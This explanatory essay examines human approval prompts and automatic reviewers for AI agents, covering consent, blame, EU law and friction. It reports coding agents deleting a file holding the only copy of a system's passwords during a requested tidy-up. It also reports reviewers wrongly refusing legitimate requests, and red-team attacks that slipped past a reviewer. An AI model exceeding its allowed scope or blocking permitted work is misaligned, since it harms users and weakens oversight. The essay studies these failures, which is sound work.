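Supporters of automatic oversight point out that many users get around prompts that annoy them, so a demanding prompt may protect only those who put up with it. An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, and it frees people to focus on plans and finished work, where they may have more to contribute.

Automatic reviewers can annoy people too. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Operation, Different Permission* that users who keep running into false refusals may disable the reviewer or grant broader permissions. They tested three models on 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules. The most accurate model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree prevented the wrong approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests, more than a fifth of those the first model had allowed.

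An automated reviewer never tires, but it can make the same mistake every time. Developers can fix such a flaw once for everybody. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack its reviewer with invented cases. After Anthropic made changes, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. But an attacker who finds a remaining flaw can use it against everybody. A thousand developers checking commands themselves would not all miss the same dangerous one, although most of Anthropic's paid testers did approve one.

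Reviewing finished work makes sense only while somebody can still undo it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a check made after a payment or message has been sent "records consent too late". Automatic review may also increase the amount of finished work. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use its automatic reviewer submit about 25% more code changes. They may already have been more productive, but if the reviewer caused the increase, their colleagues have more to read.

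### Blind spots, unstated wishes and lost skill

An automatic reviewer may miss a problem for the same reason the agent did. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

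Using a different model as the reviewer may help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that one model had produced. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may just have been a better reviewer.

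People are not an independent check either. Anthropic's testers did worse than usual on the dangerous commands that its automatic reviewer also missed.

Unstated wishes are a harder problem for software. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a written specification can only check code against itself, not against what somebody wanted. In one test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contains some junk and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four coding agents deleted that file.

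Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code never overstepped when its instructions spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of matched cases without that statement. OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three agents. This is some support for having agents ask, though the agents differ in other ways. The tests also ran without automatic permission checks, so they don't show how many of these mistakes a reviewer would have caught.

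One reply is to write the user's wishes down as rules. James Beno, of the company Agent Approve, tested this on invented agent actions in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026). Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover helped all 23 models catch more violations. For one model, the share of violations caught rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and unnecessary interruptions fell from about 77 to 12 out of 252 harmless actions. But somebody has to think of the boundaries first. A user who has forgotten which file holds the only copy of the passwords won't write a rule to protect it, and might not recognize the file name in a prompt either.

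The last objection is that people who leave approvals to software will lose the skill to step in. If no agent has asked a developer about a database for two years, the developer may not know what to do when the software reviewer finally refers a question to them. But approving routine prompts teaches people little about databases. The skill fades because the agent does the work, whoever approves it. Practising the work is a more direct remedy, and a company can arrange that whether people or software handle the approvals.

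### Approval as consent

People sign a lease mainly to accept its terms, not to check it for errors. Some requests from agents are also meant to get the user's acceptance, so a low refusal rate doesn't make them pointless.

The argument from authority starts from the premise that some actions commit a person, by spending their money, speaking in their name or changing their obligations to others. Only that person, or somebody they have authorized, can make the commitment. Software that correctly predicts they would agree still hasn't obtained their agreement. Jing and colleagues point out that the same refund can be permitted while a delegation is active and forbidden after somebody revokes the delegation.

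The best objection is that people can consent in advance. A user who has let an agent spend up to $50 a week on office supplies gains little from confirming each box of pens. Advance consent is a good reason not to ask about purchases it clearly covers, but it doesn't extend to a non-refundable flight the user never considered. Before such a purchase, Shi and DiFranzo want the agent to show the exact itinerary, final price, travellers and restrictions. A bare "shall I proceed?" may leave out what the user needs to know.

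Messages are harder to authorize in advance, because the recipient will hold the user to the exact words. A rule might safely cover "I've received your file" but not an apology, a price or a promise.

When an action affects other people, the user's consent may be necessary but not enough. Someone who asks an agent to change a group booking may have no right to cancel another passenger's seat, and an extra prompt for the user would do nothing for the passenger who lost it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. Only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge a decision, and it concerned AI design in general. Some of the agents may have had procedures that the documents didn't mention.

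Claude Code reserves some decisions for the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot turn on the automatic reviewer for people who open the project. Anthropic also designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave the automatic review mode or run the command personally, which makes it clearer whose decision it was.

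Consent also requires understanding. The volunteers in the approval study scored poorly on comprehension when the prompt gave only a short description, so many of their clicks are weak evidence of informed consent.

### Approval as a way to shift blame

Asking a user to click to approve an agent's action can shift blame to that user, even if they had little chance to judge the action. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

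One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, because they thought the system held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Early news reports still focused on human error. She doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that this account left out the designers, managers and regulators.

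She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver was partly at fault, since investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself. Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how often people take the blame in this way.

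An approval log could easily have the same effect. If the developer approves the Terraform command and loses the database, the developer's name will be in the log. Yet 86% of Anthropic's testers also approved a dangerous command. When most people fail at a task, one person's failure is hard to blame mainly on carelessness. The company that designed the prompt probably also knows far more than the developer about how people respond to it.

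We can reconcile the arguments about consent and blame if a click counts as consent only to what the prompt made clear. Somebody who approved "Pay $900, non-refundable" can fairly be held responsible for the payment, but approving "python3 setup.py" means agreeing to run a script, not necessarily to everything in it.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures suited to each system's risks, autonomy and use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

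They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Its strictest check applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

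The EU has delayed these duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that must already meet EU safety rules. An agent that helps a developer move a website would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants could.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions the Act's requirement that providers make people aware of automation bias. The causes may also lie in the workplace where people use the system. The requirement would also be difficult to enforce, because often nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided. Awareness may not help much either. In an earlier experiment, people searching for rare targets still missed many of them after being warned that they would be rare.

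*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A provider could presumably satisfy a checklist with a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. An experiment that planted wrong recommendations and counted how many people rejected them would provide much better evidence.

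### People with disabilities or little time

Demanding prompts are harder for some people than for others. Some people can't hold down four keys at once, and text that disappears after fifteen seconds can exclude slow readers and people who use screen readers. A camera that checks where users look can exclude blind people, much as some shared-space streets did.

This argument still allows for confirmation. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, call for users to be able to extend or switch off most time limits. But for web pages that make payments or delete a user's data, they also call for at least one of three safeguards: a way to reverse the action, a check for mistakes, or a chance to review and confirm it. An agent's designer could likewise offer users an undo button or a plain summary instead of a step that tests their dexterity.

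The burden of attention also falls more heavily on some people than on others. A salaried engineer is paid for the extra minutes spent reading a fuller prompt, but a freelancer on a fixed fee is not. Employers can count careful review as part of the job and allow time for it. If they don't, the people with the tightest deadlines will have the most reason to turn the prompts off.

### Monitoring attention

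Employers have to collect data about people to find out whether they are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues admit that tracking how long people spend on approvals is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. Workers can leave a prompt open while doing something else if their employer rewards long reading times, or refuse a few harmless requests if it rewards refusals.

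A planted test request collects only the worker's answer, while a camera that tracks the worker's eyes may record all day and still not show whether the worker understood the command. But planted requests make real ones harder to trust, and an employer could use missed tests as an excuse to punish workers for a badly designed prompt. Using the results to schedule breaks or improve the prompt, rather than to rank workers, would reduce that danger.

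Shi and DiFranzo warn that full logs of an agent's work can expose workers' actions and private records to people who don't need to see them. They recommend limits on who can read the logs, for what purpose and for how long.

### When friction becomes obstruction

A company can use the same techniques to trap people. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The extra steps before cancelling protected Amazon's income, but customers would have benefited from an extra step before signing up.

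Other cases are less clear. Suppose an agent asks three questions before it transfers a customer's files to a rival service. The company could correctly say that large transfers sometimes leak secrets, but that explanation would be more convincing if the agent asked the same questions before sending the files to one of the company's own partners. It also matters whether the customer can answer and move on. Asking which files to send protects the customer in a way that a fourth request to reconsider leaving does not.

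Leaving friction out can also serve the company at the user's expense. A shop that runs its own buying agent earns more if customers approve purchases without looking at the price. Companies that sell coding agents benefit when their agents interrupt people less, even if the automatic reviewer is safer. Users therefore need to be able to choose more prompts as easily as fewer. Claude Code lets them switch modes with a keyboard shortcut. But when Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default, it said people who had already chosen another mode might get a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch.
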